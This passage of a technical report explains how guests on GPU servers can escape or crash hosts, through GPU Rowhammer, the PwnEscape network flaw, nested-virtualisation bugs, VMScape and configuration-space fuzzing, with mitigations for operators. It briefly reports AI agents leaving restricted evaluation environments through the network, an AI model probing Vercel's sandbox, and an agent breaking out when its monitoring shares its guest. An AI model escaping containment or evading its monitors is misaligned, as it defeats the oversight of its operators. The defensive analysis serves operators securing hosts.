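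Uncorrectable errors can also let an attacker take control of the host. After an error, the driver takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the GPU's programs, and the GPU can still use the corrupted page-table entry until then. If the IOMMU is off, the attacker needs less than one millisecond to change the host's memory and become root, and keeps root access after the GPU crashes. If the IOMMU is on, the attacker has to go through the driver, and the researchers found it hard to do that in the time available.

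A silent corruption doesn't stop anything, so the attacker has no deadline. GPUThor used one to alter a page table, then followed GPUBreach's route through the driver to gain root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips without triggering uncorrectable errors took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

That result comes from a single triple flip on one card, too little to estimate how often an attacker would succeed on others. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root access on all four models with ECC on, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, since both triple flips in the tests without ECC occurred on that model.

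### What the attack would gain inside a virtual machine

None of the researchers tried to escape from a virtual machine with its own GPU. *GPUBreach* deals with GPUs attached directly to a host or shared by containers, and GPUThor's ECC-enabled tests used a card with a single user. Any claim about what passthrough would change is therefore an inference from how the attack works.

Bits would still flip if the GPU program ran inside a virtual machine, because a hypervisor doesn't limit how often the program activates a row of GPU memory. Lin and colleagues reached their three cloud GPUs from inside virtual machines and gained control of each card's memory in 72 seconds or less.

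The next step would probably be easier than on a bare host. A hypervisor normally maps all of the guest's memory for the GPU. Unless the guest has set up a second layer of DMA tables, a program that controlled the GPU's page tables could access the guest kernel's memory directly, much as GeForge does on a host without an IOMMU. Even if the guest did restrict the GPU to the driver's buffers, the flaws that GPUBreach exploits should still let the attacker take control of the guest's kernel, because the guest runs the same driver.

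The host's IOMMU would still confine the GPU to that guest, and the corrupted driver would have no privileges on the host. To escape the guest, the attacker would need another weakness, such as unsafe ATS settings or a flaw in the hypervisor's virtual devices, like those described in the next section.

A customer who rents a whole virtual machine already controls its kernel, so they would gain almost nothing from the attack. It matters more to an operator who relies on the guest's kernel to restrain the workload, as in the design Marczykowski-Górecki recommended for Golem. In that setup, an ordinary GPU program on a vulnerable card could break out of its container and then use the GPU's control registers to hang the card and perhaps the host. An AI agent that can run its own GPU code would have the same opportunity if its monitoring software ran in the same guest.

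Sharing one card among several guests is riskier, because NVIDIA's driver then runs on the host. *GPUBreach* lists its exploit's effect on MIG as unknown. The exploit needs unified memory, which moves pages automatically between the GPU and the CPU, to position the page tables, so it doesn't work on vGPU configurations that turn unified memory off.

### Data-centre cards

The GPUs that train the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6, and none of these studies has produced a bit flip in a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer tested an A100, and Lin and colleagues tested an A30, a smaller card with HBM2, at all their hammering intensities. NVIDIA reported no flips on cards with HBM2e, according to The Next Web. Several data-centre cards with GDDR6, including the L4, L40 and A10, also showed none.

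Finding no flips on some cards is reassuring but not conclusive. The A6000 went from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year because researchers found a better pattern, with no change to the card. Lin and colleagues think the unaffected cards may have a different version of target row refresh that requires a different pattern. They also tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards. In newer memory such as HBM3 and GDDR7, on-chip error correction may also hide single flips from researchers.

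The Next Web relays a report that privilege escalation can still work on the A100. The paper argues only that a triple flip would get past the A100's ECC, which has the same strength as the A6000's, and nobody has yet caused one on an A100. Some attacks would do less harm even if they became possible, because the A100 and later server GPUs can often confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so other users would keep working.

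### NVIDIA's notice and the possible fixes

NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August 2026, a few days before the paper. The Next Web summarises the notice's advice as turning on ECC and IOMMU isolation together, monitoring the GPU's error reports and restricting untrusted workloads. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, warned its sites that updating the driver would not fully solve the problem. It told administrators to check that the IOMMU is both enabled and "actively enforcing DMA isolation", a check that a host in IOMMU passthrough mode would fail.

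ECC and the IOMMU are still worth having. With both enabled, GPUThor could reach the host only through rare silent errors, whereas an attack on the A6000 without them succeeded in about a minute. The researchers suggest several stronger measures.

| Measure | What it would do | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Correct isolated flips | 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed on GDDR6 cards |
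| Driver checks on everything the GPU writes | Close GPUBreach's route into the host's kernel | Doesn't protect other users' data on the card |
| Page tables in a separate part of GPU memory | Stop programs from hammering the rows beside them | Requires changes to the driver |
| No small pages | Make an attacker use 16 to 256 times more memory to position a page table | Up to 256 times longer to access pages that move between CPU and GPU |
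| Monitoring of corrected errors | Reveal an attack in progress | The counter largely stops after a few thousand errors |
| Stronger ECC | Handle several flips in one block | More memory and bandwidth for check data |
| A counter for every row | Refresh a row's neighbours before they can flip | Requires new memory chips |

Only new hardware can stop the bit flips, which is why The Next Web writes that there is no patch. Software can, however, fix the flaws in the driver. The *GPUBreach* team reported them to NVIDIA in November 2025 and proposed copying each message into private memory and checking its values before use. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The *GPUThor* attack could still use the same route the following year. Checking the messages would also protect the host from a GPU compromised in some other way, such as through its firmware.

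An operator who can't wait for either fix can stop sharing cards. GPUThor advises against putting customers who don't trust each other on the same GPU and, where avoidable, against letting untrusted people run their own GPU code. The second recommendation rules out the business of renting GPUs, and the first makes it more expensive. Whole-card passthrough, which Fly.io used, also keeps the vulnerable driver off the host.

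## PwnEscape: leaving a virtual machine through the host's network code

A virtual machine with its own GPU still needs a network connection and a disk, which software on the host usually supplies. PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in Linux's networking code that became public in October 2026, let a guest read parts of the host's memory. The researchers who found it then took over the host in a laboratory.

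### The Vercel challenge

The cloud company Vercel sells Vercel Sandbox, a service in which AI agents can run untrusted code. Each sandbox is a virtual machine on Firecracker, the small hypervisor that Fly.io also uses. A container inside the virtual machine holds the customer's program, but Vercel relies only on the virtual machine for security. It assumes that hostile code may control the guest's kernel.

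On 18 August 2026, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total to break out of its sandbox within two weeks. Earlier that year, AI agents at several companies had left restricted evaluation environments through the network, not by breaking out of a virtual machine. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that these incidents prompted the challenge. Vercel's chief technology officer had already tested the sandbox with an AI model, which didn't escape but mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test ideas and wrote a fuzzer.

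Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes how his team at the security company pwn.ai looked for ways to influence the host's kernel without attacking KVM. They found the flaw within three days. People chose the questions and decided what counted as evidence, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the source-code analysis. The team spent less than $700 on AI models, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

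Vercel rated this the only critical finding in the challenge and paid $50,000, its maximum for one report. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported that Vercel's chief executive announced a "KVM zero day" in early October. Details published later that month showed that the mistake was in Linux's code for IPv4, the most common internet protocol, not in KVM.

### A header checked once and changed afterwards

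An IPv4 packet begins with a header that gives its source, its destination and the header's own length. The header is normally 20 bytes long, but optional fields can extend it. The four-bit length field counts units of four bytes, so the longest possible header is 15 × 4 = 60 bytes.

The packet's content follows this header and usually has a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum for the host to calculate. It sends two numbers with the packet: the position where the calculation should start, and the distance from there to the place where the host should write the result. In a legitimate packet, that place is after the IPv4 header. Yibelo points out that by sending these numbers, the guest not only describes the packet but also authorises a later write into it.

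The host checked these numbers when the packet arrived, while other headers could still come before the IPv4 header. A position could therefore be far enough from the start of the packet to pass the check but still fall inside the IPv4 header. Yibelo's demonstration used a packet of only 28 bytes.

| Stage | What the host does | Header length in the packet |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Checks the header and accepts it | 20 bytes |
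| Routing | Decides where to send the packet | 20 bytes |
| Delayed checksum | Writes the result inside the header, over the length | Changes to 60 bytes |
| Splitting the packet for sending | Copies the header without checking its length again | 60 bytes |

The last stage copied 60 bytes from a 28-byte packet, so 32 of them came from the host memory next to it. The host then sent those bytes out as if they were optional header fields.

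Programmers call this kind of mistake "time of check to time of use". Each piece of code was reasonable if the header stayed the same, but the delayed write changed it. Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* quotes a message from Michael Tsirkin, a kernel developer at Red Hat, who wrote that a packet with bad checksum information could "cause a bunch of mischief".

### Why the IOMMU didn't stop it

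In this attack, the guest's network card was implemented in software. The guest put a packet in its own memory, and the host's CPU copied it and did all the remaining processing. The hypervisor's second-stage page tables restrict the guest's code and the IOMMU restricts devices, so neither restricted the host's kernel as it read its own memory on the guest's behalf.

If the packet left through a physical network card, the card would fetch it by DMA and the IOMMU would check that access. The IOMMU would allow it, because the leaked bytes would already be in a buffer that the card had permission to read. The attack doesn't need a GPU, so a customer who rented a virtual machine without one could attack a GPU customer on the same server.

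GPUBreach got past the IOMMU in a similar way, through NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. Whole-card passthrough removes that driver but leaves the host's network code in place.

### On Vercel's servers and in the laboratory

Yibelo's team demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's production servers, and Vercel confirmed it, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. Each packet disclosed about 32 bytes, Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, and an attacker could repeat the process to collect more.

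The researchers took over a host only on their own machines. There they used the leak to make controlled changes to the host kernel's memory, 64 bytes at a time, and eventually ran code as root. Clubic reports that the tests also crashed a server and its virtual machines. Vercel's bounty notice described the finding as an escape to the host with access to other customers' data, so early reports implied that all of this had happened on Vercel's servers.

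In November Yibelo published a full escape from Firecracker, again in a laboratory. He ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that removes most of Firecracker's privileges and limits the files and system calls it can use. As iTnews notes, production systems aren't meant to run that way. The jailer would restrict an attacker who took over the Firecracker process, but it might be weak protection here because the attacker could already change the memory of the kernel that enforces those limits.

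If an attacker gained root on the host, passthrough would no longer protect the data or models of any GPU customer on the server.

### Fixing the hosts

Kernel developers accepted a fix on 8 October and merged it into the main version of Linux on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. The kernel now drops packets if the checksum calculation doesn't start after the IPv4 header. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* says this check covers five routes through the network code. Tsirkin calls it an additional safeguard, and Gerke reports that a fuller check of the information arriving with each packet is still to come.

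The kernel developers traced the mistake to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Whichever hypervisor program they use, operators who run their own KVM hosts with virtio-net, the usual virtual network card, need the fix. Amazon said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack outside research.

The Linux kernel's vulnerability team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. The difference matters little for a rented virtual machine, where the customer usually has root. It matters more if an operator confines an AI agent to an unprivileged account inside the guest and relies on that account as a second barrier.

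The operator has to fix the problem by installing a new kernel on the host and restarting it; a customer can't do this from inside a virtual machine. The hosting company Netcup began doing this, while its competitor Hetzner first installed a temporary filter. Restarting a GPU server is particularly disruptive because guests with a passed-through card are hard to move to another host, so a long training job may have to stop.

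Waiting is risky too. Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at Perplexity AI, said that after seeing a screenshot of the bounty notice, his team rediscovered the flaw in under two hours with an AI assistant. They needed only the word "VirtIO" as a hint. SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of their fixes at the end of October.

### Other host code that a GPU guest uses

The network code is one of several parts of the host that process input from a guest with its own GPU.

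| Service | What the guest sends | Where the host handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual network card | Packets and instructions for finishing them | Hypervisor program, then the kernel's network code |
| Virtual disk | Requests to read and write blocks | Hypervisor program, then the kernel's storage code |
| Other emulated devices | Reads and writes of imitation registers | Hypervisor program |
| Management channel | Messages to and from an agent | Kernel and the operator's management software |
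| GPU setup | Reads and writes of configuration space | vfio-pci and the hypervisor program |

Two months before the PwnEscape fix, a report on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) described another flaw in the network path. A guest could crash the host by sending a malformed packet through a tap device, which connects a virtual network card to the host's network. Developers had already fixed the same mistake in one part of the tap code but missed another. The attack would stop every virtual machine on the server, but it discloses no data.

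Emulated devices are also attractive targets. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) describes how the security company escaped a major hypervisor at a hacking competition. Its researchers chose to attack device emulation over the host's side of virtio devices and nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines, because device emulation handled the most attacker-controlled input for the amount of code. Mišetić's *From virtio-snd 0-day to hypervisor escape* describes a breakout from QEMU through a virtual sound card, which few AI workloads need.

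Management agents are programs that let an operator start jobs, collect logs or check on a guest. They often communicate over vsock, a type of Linux connection between a guest and its host that needs no network configuration. A guest disconnected from the network can therefore still have a channel open to the host. rahalkar.dev's *Breaking Isolation Boundaries* (2026) presents a 2025 flaw in vsock, CVE-2025-21756, as a virtual machine escape. The host's end of an agent needs to be secured as carefully as a public web server, because the guest can send it anything.

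### Zapscape and nested virtualization

KVM also had serious flaws in 2026. One of them, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), became public in August and affects hosts that offer nested virtualization to untrusted guests.

An address used inside a nested virtual machine goes through three sets of page tables: the inner guest's, the outer guest's and the host's. The CPU can apply only two sets, so KVM combines the last two into "shadow" page tables and keeps them up to date. Kim's *Zapscape* reports that KVM could free one of these tables while still using it. An attacker who controlled the outer guest's kernel could exploit this to run code as root on the host. The choice of hypervisor program makes no difference, because the bug is in KVM itself.

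The flaw was in Linux from July 2020 to July 2026. Kim demonstrated it on an emulated AMD processor and says the program would need changes to work in a real cloud, though he doesn't consider them difficult. The Hacker News (2026) advises operators who offer nested virtualization to install the fix.

Kim had reported a related flaw, Januscape, a month earlier, which had been in Linux for 16 years. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains that developers had paid little attention to the shadow-table code because most virtual machines use the CPU's own second-stage translation and never run it.

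Another flaw in nested virtualization, this one affecting only AMD hosts, followed in November. Researchers used it to read about 127 GB of memory on a host at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*. PwnEscape disclosed far less memory on Vercel's servers. The researchers also made a controlled 32-byte write to the DigitalOcean host's memory.

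Operators can avoid all three flaws by turning off nested virtualization. A guest that only trains or runs a model doesn't need it. An AI agent that builds and tests its own virtual machines might need it, and its operator would have to decide whether the feature is worth the risk.

### VMScape leaks through the processor

VMScape (2025), from ETH Zurich, is an attack that needs no faulty check in the host's code. To save time, a CPU uses what has run recently to predict which instructions a program will run next, and starts on them early. A guest and the QEMU process that serves it can take turns on the same CPU core, so the guest's activity can influence the predictions made for QEMU.

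The attacker's guest makes the CPU start executing the wrong instructions in QEMU. The CPU discards the results once it detects the mistake, but traces remain in its cache, and the guest can use timing to infer data from QEMU's memory. Processor makers had already added protections to stop guests from influencing the host's branch predictions. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, the resulting isolation is incomplete.

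SC Media reports that the attack read 32 bytes per second with 98.7% accuracy. It could leak a disk encryption key within 128 seconds, enough time to read 4,096 bytes. The whole attack, including the search for the right place in memory, took less than 13 minutes but succeeded only 43% of the time.

| | PwnEscape | VMScape |
|---|---|---|
| What the guest exploits | A mistake in the host's network code | A CPU predictor shared with the host |
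| Memory disclosed | About 32 bytes per packet, from beside the packet | 32 bytes per second, from the QEMU process |
| Can it change the host's memory? | Yes, in the laboratory | No |
| Does the IOMMU check it? | No | No |

At VMScape's speed, copying a 16 GB language model would take about 16 years. The attack threatens keys and passwords much more than model weights, though a stolen key might unlock a disk that stores the weights. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing protections can address the problem on Intel processors, and Linux developers have released patches that apply them.

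### How much a smaller hypervisor helps

A guest has fewer ways to attack a hypervisor that emulates fewer devices. Firecracker has no virtual sound card, so Mišetić's attack can't work on it. The type of isolation also makes a measurable difference. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products on measures including the host code they expose, the information they leak and their history of flaws. It found clear design differences between small virtual machines, containers and sandboxes that run their own kernel outside the host's, but not between products of the same type.

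PwnEscape shows the limit of this approach. Firecracker is about as small as a practical hypervisor gets, yet it passed packets to the same Linux network code that QEMU uses. Counting the hypervisor's lines of code leaves out the host kernel. VMScape doesn't depend on the number of emulated devices either. It was demonstrated against QEMU, but Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor also run as ordinary host processes, and even a small process can have a key in its memory. Operators renting out whole GPUs can't use Firecracker anyway.

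An operator could keep a guest's packets away from the host's network code by giving the guest a physical network card as well as a GPU. The IOMMU would then confine that card. But the operator would face the problems of resets, firmware and ATS for a second device, and could no longer filter the guest's traffic on the host. Vercel runs its sandbox firewall on the host so that code in the guest can't turn it off. With a passed-through card, the operator would need to put the firewall in the card or in a network switch outside the server.

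Some workloads don't need a network. A training job, for example, could read its data from one virtual disk and write the finished model to another. Removing the network card would have blocked PwnEscape, and it would also close the network routes that AI agents used in 2026.

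## The IBM and Boston University fuzzing study: guest writes that crash the host

A guest with its own GPU can read and write the card's configuration space, the registers used to identify and set up the card, through the host. Researchers at Boston University, IBM and Red Hat found that a single such write could crash the server and every other guest on it. The attack doesn't reveal anyone's data, but it requires neither a malicious card nor a flaw in the hypervisor's memory protection. On a Linux guest, the root user can write to configuration space with the standard command `setpci`.

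Hubertus Franke of IBM presented the study in Tokyo on 13 December 2025. The programme for his session, Linux Plumbers Conference's *VFIO/IOMMU/PCI MC* (2025), lists VFIO's maintainer, Williamson, among the organisers. Earlier that year, the team demonstrated the attack at IEEE HOST, a hardware security conference, and took second place in its hacking competition, according to Red Hat Research's *BU-Red Hat vulnerability research recognized at IEEE hardware hacking competition* (2025).

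### Random writes from inside a guest

Google had fuzzed PCIe to prepare for a compromised card, whereas this team assumed the attacker was in the guest. A student poster by Desai (2024) describes an early version of the experiment, on a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon processor running QEMU and KVM. The researchers passed through a Mellanox ConnectX-6 network card and a Samsung NVMe drive (a solid-state drive that connects over PCIe). They wrote values to the extended part of each device's configuration space, which begins after the first 256 bytes.

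The full study added GPUs and wrote random data at random positions throughout the space. IBM has published the fuzzing program, so an operator can run it on other hardware.

A four-byte write to a 4,096-byte region can go to any of 4,096 / 4 = 1,024 aligned positions and carry any of 2³² values, which gives 2¹⁰ × 2³² = 2⁴² possible writes, or about 4.4 trillion. If a failure requires two writes in the right order, there are 2⁸⁴ possible pairs, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

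### Ten failures on four kinds of device

Rajapaksha, Koteshwara and colleagues recorded ten failures. A SmartNIC, which appears in two of them, is a network card with its own processors.

| No. | Device | Customer's environment | Writes needed | What failed | Where the writes went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVMe drive | Virtual machine | One | Host, or a device reset | Unassigned, extended space |
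| 2 | NVMe drive | Virtual machine | One | Device | Unassigned, extended space |
| 3 | NVMe drive | Virtual machine | One | Host | Unassigned, extended space |
| 4 | NVMe drive | Virtual machine | One | Device | Unassigned, extended space |
| 5 | GPU | Virtual machine | One | Host | Unassigned, extended space |
| 6 | GPU | Virtual machine | Several | Host | Unassigned, extended space |
| 7 | GPU | Virtual machine | Several | Host | Unassigned, extended space |
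| 8 | Network card | Virtual machine | One | Host | Power management registers, first 256 bytes |
| 9 | SmartNIC | Bare metal | One | Device | Extended space, under investigation by the vendor |
| 10 | SmartNIC | Bare metal | Several | Device, or its network connection | Extended space, under investigation by the vendor |

All three GPU failures crashed the host. One required a single write, and the other two required several. Across all the devices, seven failures required only one write.

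A device crash is less serious at first, because the other guests keep running. But the device can't recover, and the operator can't assign it to anyone else until the whole system restarts. The operator then has to leave the card idle or interrupt every customer on the server.

The two bare-metal failures happened on servers that a customer rents whole, with no hypervisor. Crashing such a server would mostly hurt the customer who did it. But the cloud provider may use a SmartNIC to manage the server, and the researchers warn that these failures can affect the provider's control systems.

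The table counts failures rather than products, and it doesn't list models. In May 2025 Rajapaksha, a doctoral student at Boston University, wrote in the mailing-list thread *[RFC PATCH 0/2] vfio/pci* (2025) that five devices were affected, all of them GPUs or storage devices from two manufacturers. Five devices are enough to rule out a single defective card as the cause, but far too few to estimate what share of GPUs have the problem. The study also doesn't report how often such crashes happen in real data centres.

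All the failures involved physical functions. Some PCIe cards can appear as one physical function, which has full control of the card, and several virtual functions, which have less control, so that several guests can share the card. The researchers have not yet investigated virtual functions. This gap matters less for whole-GPU passthrough because the guest receives the physical function.

*From device passthrough to host passout*, a related paper listed by IBM Research, reports the same kind of failure in GPUs, NVMe drives and network adapters on production-grade servers. It attributes the crashes to a combination of undocumented registers, fragile changes of hardware state and inconsistent error handling by the server.

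In the 2014 tests of Xen and KVM, a guest had already crashed the host with malformed interrupt messages. Boston University quotes Rajapaksha as saying that this is the first work his team knows of to crash a host from a guest by writing to unassigned configuration space.

### Registers that belong to no listed feature

Configuration space starts with a 64-byte header, followed by capabilities, which are groups of registers for standard features such as power management or error reporting. Each capability begins with an identifying number and a pointer to the next, so software can find them all by following the chain. An unassigned register is one outside both the header and the chain.

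The researchers learned from manufacturers that the registers behind the crashes belonged to hidden, vendor-specific sets. The writes that caused the failures were "legal but unexpected", in the words of the talk's abstract. PCIe permits them, but the card isn't designed to handle them.

VFIO already restricts some registers. A comment in *VFIO PCI config space virtualization* (Williamson, 2012) explains that the code has to give the guest's driver a lot of flexibility without trusting it with every field. For each byte of configuration space, vfio-pci records which capability the byte belongs to and applies that capability's rules. The rules for unassigned bytes pass every access to the real card.

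Suppose the last capability on a GPU ends at position 0x3FF, and a guest writes four bytes at 0x8F0.

1. The CPU interrupts the guest, and KVM passes the write to QEMU.
2. QEMU doesn't emulate a register at 0x8F0, so it forwards the write to vfio-pci.
3. vfio-pci finds no capability at that position and sends the write on.
4. The root port above the GPU delivers the write and waits for a completion. PCIe requires a reply to a configuration write, though not to an ordinary write to memory.
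5. The value reaches a hidden register, and the GPU stops answering.
6. The root port gives up waiting and reports an error to the host.

The IOMMU has no part in this sequence because it checks requests that a card sends to memory, and this write goes from the CPU to the card.

Step 5 is the least certain. The researchers suspect the devices, because one failed in a similar way on two systems after a write to the same region. But they didn't have enough access to the hardware on the cloud servers they used to tell whether the write itself caused the error or the device did something harmful afterwards.

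### Reading the error log

Rajapaksha posted part of a host's log from one of the crashes in the mailing-list thread. In the log, the root port at c0:01.1 reported a fatal error through Advanced Error Reporting (AER), the PCIe mechanism for classifying errors and reporting them to the host. The port's error status was 0x00004000.

Each bit in this status register stands for one kind of error. The hexadecimal digit 4 is in the fourth place from the right, so the number equals 4 × 16³ = 2¹⁴, and only bit 14 is set, counting from 0. Bit 14 means a completion timeout, which Linux prints as "CmpltTO". The root port had sent a request to the device and received no reply in time.

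The log also included a mask, 0x07a10000, which marks the errors that the port does not report. Bit 14 is 0 in the mask, so the port reported the timeout. PCIe classifies a completion timeout as non-fatal by default, so software on this server, probably its firmware, must have reclassified it as fatal. Some hosts halt when they receive a fatal error.

On another system, with a different device, the CPU raised a machine check exception, which signals a serious hardware fault. The exception's code ended in 0e0b, which indicates a general input–output error. A bit in the same code was set to indicate that the processor's state might be corrupt, and an operating system can't safely continue after such a warning.

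### A filter for unassigned registers

Rajapaksha had opened the thread on 26 April 2025 by posting two patches for VFIO as a request for comments, the usual way to ask kernel developers for feedback on an idea. The first patch blocks guests' access to unassigned registers. The second records attempts to access them, so that an administrator can investigate a suspicious guest.

The code for blocking is short. Rajapaksha (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 1/2] block accesses to unassigned PCI config regions*, adds a second set of rules, with no read or write function, for unassigned bytes. When an administrator turns blocking on, vfio-pci uses these rules, and the guest's attempts to access those bytes never reach the card.

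The administrator controls the filter with three settings. `block_pci_unassigned_write` blocks writes, and `block_pci_unassigned_read` blocks reads. `uaccess_allow_ids` exempts particular device models, because some need access to their unassigned registers to work. Both kinds of blocking are off by default. Blocking writes alone would have covered every failure the team had seen by May 2025, since none came from a read.

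The filter would stop seven of the ten failures in the later table. It wouldn't stop failure 8, which came from a write to the standard power management capability. Failures 9 and 10 occurred on bare-metal servers, where the customer controls the operating system and can leave the filter out.

One reviewer of the first patch asked what "unassigned" meant and how the errors reached the system. They pointed out that on PCIe, settings in the root port should control whether an error becomes a system-wide alarm. A badly configured server could therefore be part of the problem, along with the card.

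### A device bug or the kernel's job

Gunthorpe, who helped design VFIO's newer interface, at first doubted that accessing an unassigned register could do this. He expected a device to answer a read either with a constant such as 0 or with an error, and the server to turn that error into all ones. After seeing the log, he called the timeout a device bug and suggested that the team had one defective device and should talk to its supplier.

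Rajapaksha replied that there were five devices. His team had reported the problem to both manufacturers more than two months earlier, and neither had yet explained the cause. Gunthorpe called this "awful" but didn't change his mind about the patch. He thought supporting virtualisation takes more than making a PCIe card that works with VFIO, and that manufacturers have to design hardware that contains its own errors.

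He was just as critical of the server that had turned a PCIe error into a machine check exception. He argued that nobody can contain an error once the firmware has done that, so such a server isn't suitable for hosting virtual machines. He would have liked the kernel to detect these servers, but thought it impossible because containment depends on so many details of the processor and firmware.

Williamson's main question was whether the patch would fix the underlying problem or only block one way of triggering it. If the crash results from something the device does after the write, a guest might cause the same behaviour through MMIO registers, which it can access without the host's involvement. VFIO can't intercept every MMIO access, because that would make passthrough too slow to be worthwhile. Configuration space is easier to filter, since the host already intercepts those accesses and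 drivers make few of them. But Williamson noted that some standard capabilities in configuration space contain device-specific registers with undocumented behaviour.

Rajapaksha hadn't tested MMIO, and in December the team still described that work as in progress. For GPUs, Marczykowski-Górecki had already answered much of Williamson's question in 2024, when guests in his tests hung NVIDIA cards through their control registers. A filter on configuration space wouldn't have prevented those hangs. It would still block an attack that can take only one write, and protect the host from a customer who accidentally wrote to the wrong register.

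The developers also disagreed about where to put a filter. Gunthorpe wrote in his last reply, on 26 May 2025, that the kernel doesn't need to prevent an error that stays contained to one device. He expected any serious virtual machine provider to control configuration space tightly, and thought it would be easier to add an option to QEMU that blocks every address outside the capability chain. Rajapaksha preferred the kernel because QEMU isn't the only program that uses VFIO. DPDK, a toolkit that lets ordinary programs drive network cards directly, also uses it, without a virtual machine.

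| Where the filter runs | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU | Guests that run on QEMU | A guest that takes over QEMU can skip it |
| vfio-pci | Every program that uses VFIO | The kernel doesn't know which hidden registers are safe |
| The device | All users, including bare-metal customers | Manufacturers have to change their products |

Whether the filter is in QEMU or the kernel matters only if a hostile guest can break into QEMU. A kernel filter would then be stronger, but not by much on NVIDIA cards, which also expose a copy of their configuration registers through MMIO. QEMU intercepts accesses to this copy and handles them like any other configuration access. An attacker who controlled QEMU could write to the copy directly, bypassing a filter in vfio-pci's configuration code.

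Gunthorpe also objected to the patch's three settings and wanted the kernel, at most, to keep a list of problem devices. Williamson thought settings might be hard to avoid if blocking became a general policy, but he agreed that any fix for a particular device should apply automatically. A list requires somebody to find each bad register first, while the team's filter can block registers that nobody has tested.

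### What Xen and VFIO did about earlier crashes

Hypervisor developers had faced a similar choice in 2015, when Xen's advisory XSA-120 described how a guest could crash the host through the command register, a standard part of every device's configuration space. One bit in this register makes the device respond to its MMIO addresses. A guest could turn the bit off and then access the device's registers, and the device would reject the access as an unsupported request. On many servers this is harmless, because a read returns all ones and a write has no effect. Other servers treated the rejection as a serious fault and raised a non-maskable interrupt, which could crash the host. Xen's developers responded by limiting the guest's control of the command register.

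VFIO had the same weakness until 2020, when it became CVE-2020-12888. Williamson wrote the fix, which works in three stages.

1. When a guest turns off the device's memory, vfio-pci removes the mappings that let the guest reach the MMIO registers.
2. If the guest tries to use those registers, the CPU finds no mapping and the kernel takes over. It returns an error to the program instead of letting the access reach the device.
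3. When the guest turns the memory back on, the kernel restores each mapping the next time the guest needs it.

The kernel intervenes only while the device's memory is off, so normal use stays fast.

This is a good precedent for Rajapaksha's patch. In 2020, too, developers could have blamed the servers for overreacting to a harmless error, but VFIO's developers protected them anyway. However, the kernel has less information about unassigned registers than about the memory bit, which has the same meaning on every PCIe device. A driver has no good reason to use memory that it has turned off, but an unassigned register can do anything, and blocking it may break a device that depends on it.

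XSA-124, another Xen advisory from 2015, supports the sceptics. In it, Xen warned that devices can have undocumented or non-standard functions that make passthrough unsafe, including other ways to reach configuration space. Developers can't make a hypervisor filter functions they don't know about. Xen had no general patch, and the practical remedy was to avoid giving such devices to untrusted guests. For Fly.io or any other GPU rental service, following that advice would mean not renting out the affected cards.

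### What an operator can do without the patch

When Franke spoke in December 2025, getting the patch into the official kernel was still one of the team's next steps. Even a recent kernel may not block these writes, so an operator who wants the protection should check whether the host's version of VFIO has the three settings.

The team also proposed a more precise filter, modelled on the IOMMU. VFIO would keep a table of valid configuration regions for each device and check each guest access against it, allowing safe accesses and blocking or emulating the others. The device's driver would most likely supply the table, though the firmware might eventually do so. This would solve the problem of devices that need some of their hidden registers, if manufacturers were willing to say which ones are safe.

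Two temporary measures need no new code. One is to give the guest an older virtual motherboard, which QEMU models on Intel's i440FX chipset. That chipset predates PCIe, so the guest sees only the first 256 bytes of configuration space. This would block the writes behind failures 1 to 7 but not failure 8, and the guest would lose any feature that needs the extended space. The other is kernel lockdown, a Linux mode that stops even root from writing to configuration space through the kernel's device files. This works only if the operator supplies the guest's kernel and the workload can't break into it. Lockdown could suit a company confining its own AI agents, but a cloud customer who chooses the kernel can leave it off.

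A provider that maintains its own hypervisor can add a filter to it. *From device passthrough to host passout* reports that filtering in the hypervisor blocked the unsafe operations and kept the devices working.

Manufacturers could make all of this unnecessary by having their cards reject dangerous writes, or by giving the host a list of registers to keep from guests. Until they do, an operator can run IBM's fuzzing program on a spare machine before renting out a new model of GPU. The spare machine should have the same server model and firmware as the production machines, because the server's error settings affect whether a card that stops responding crashes the host.

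## A failing GPU: how one card's fault stops the whole server

In March 2024, a user of the Proxmox virtualisation platform called mpl asked for help in *PVE Host crashes with NMI on Guest reboot*. The server had one H100, which was assigned to a single virtual machine and worked there. But whenever the guest rebooted, the host crashed with a non-maskable interrupt (NMI). The crashes involved no attack, and they happened even though the IOMMU was on, the H100 was alone in its IOMMU group, and the host wasn't running an NVIDIA driver.

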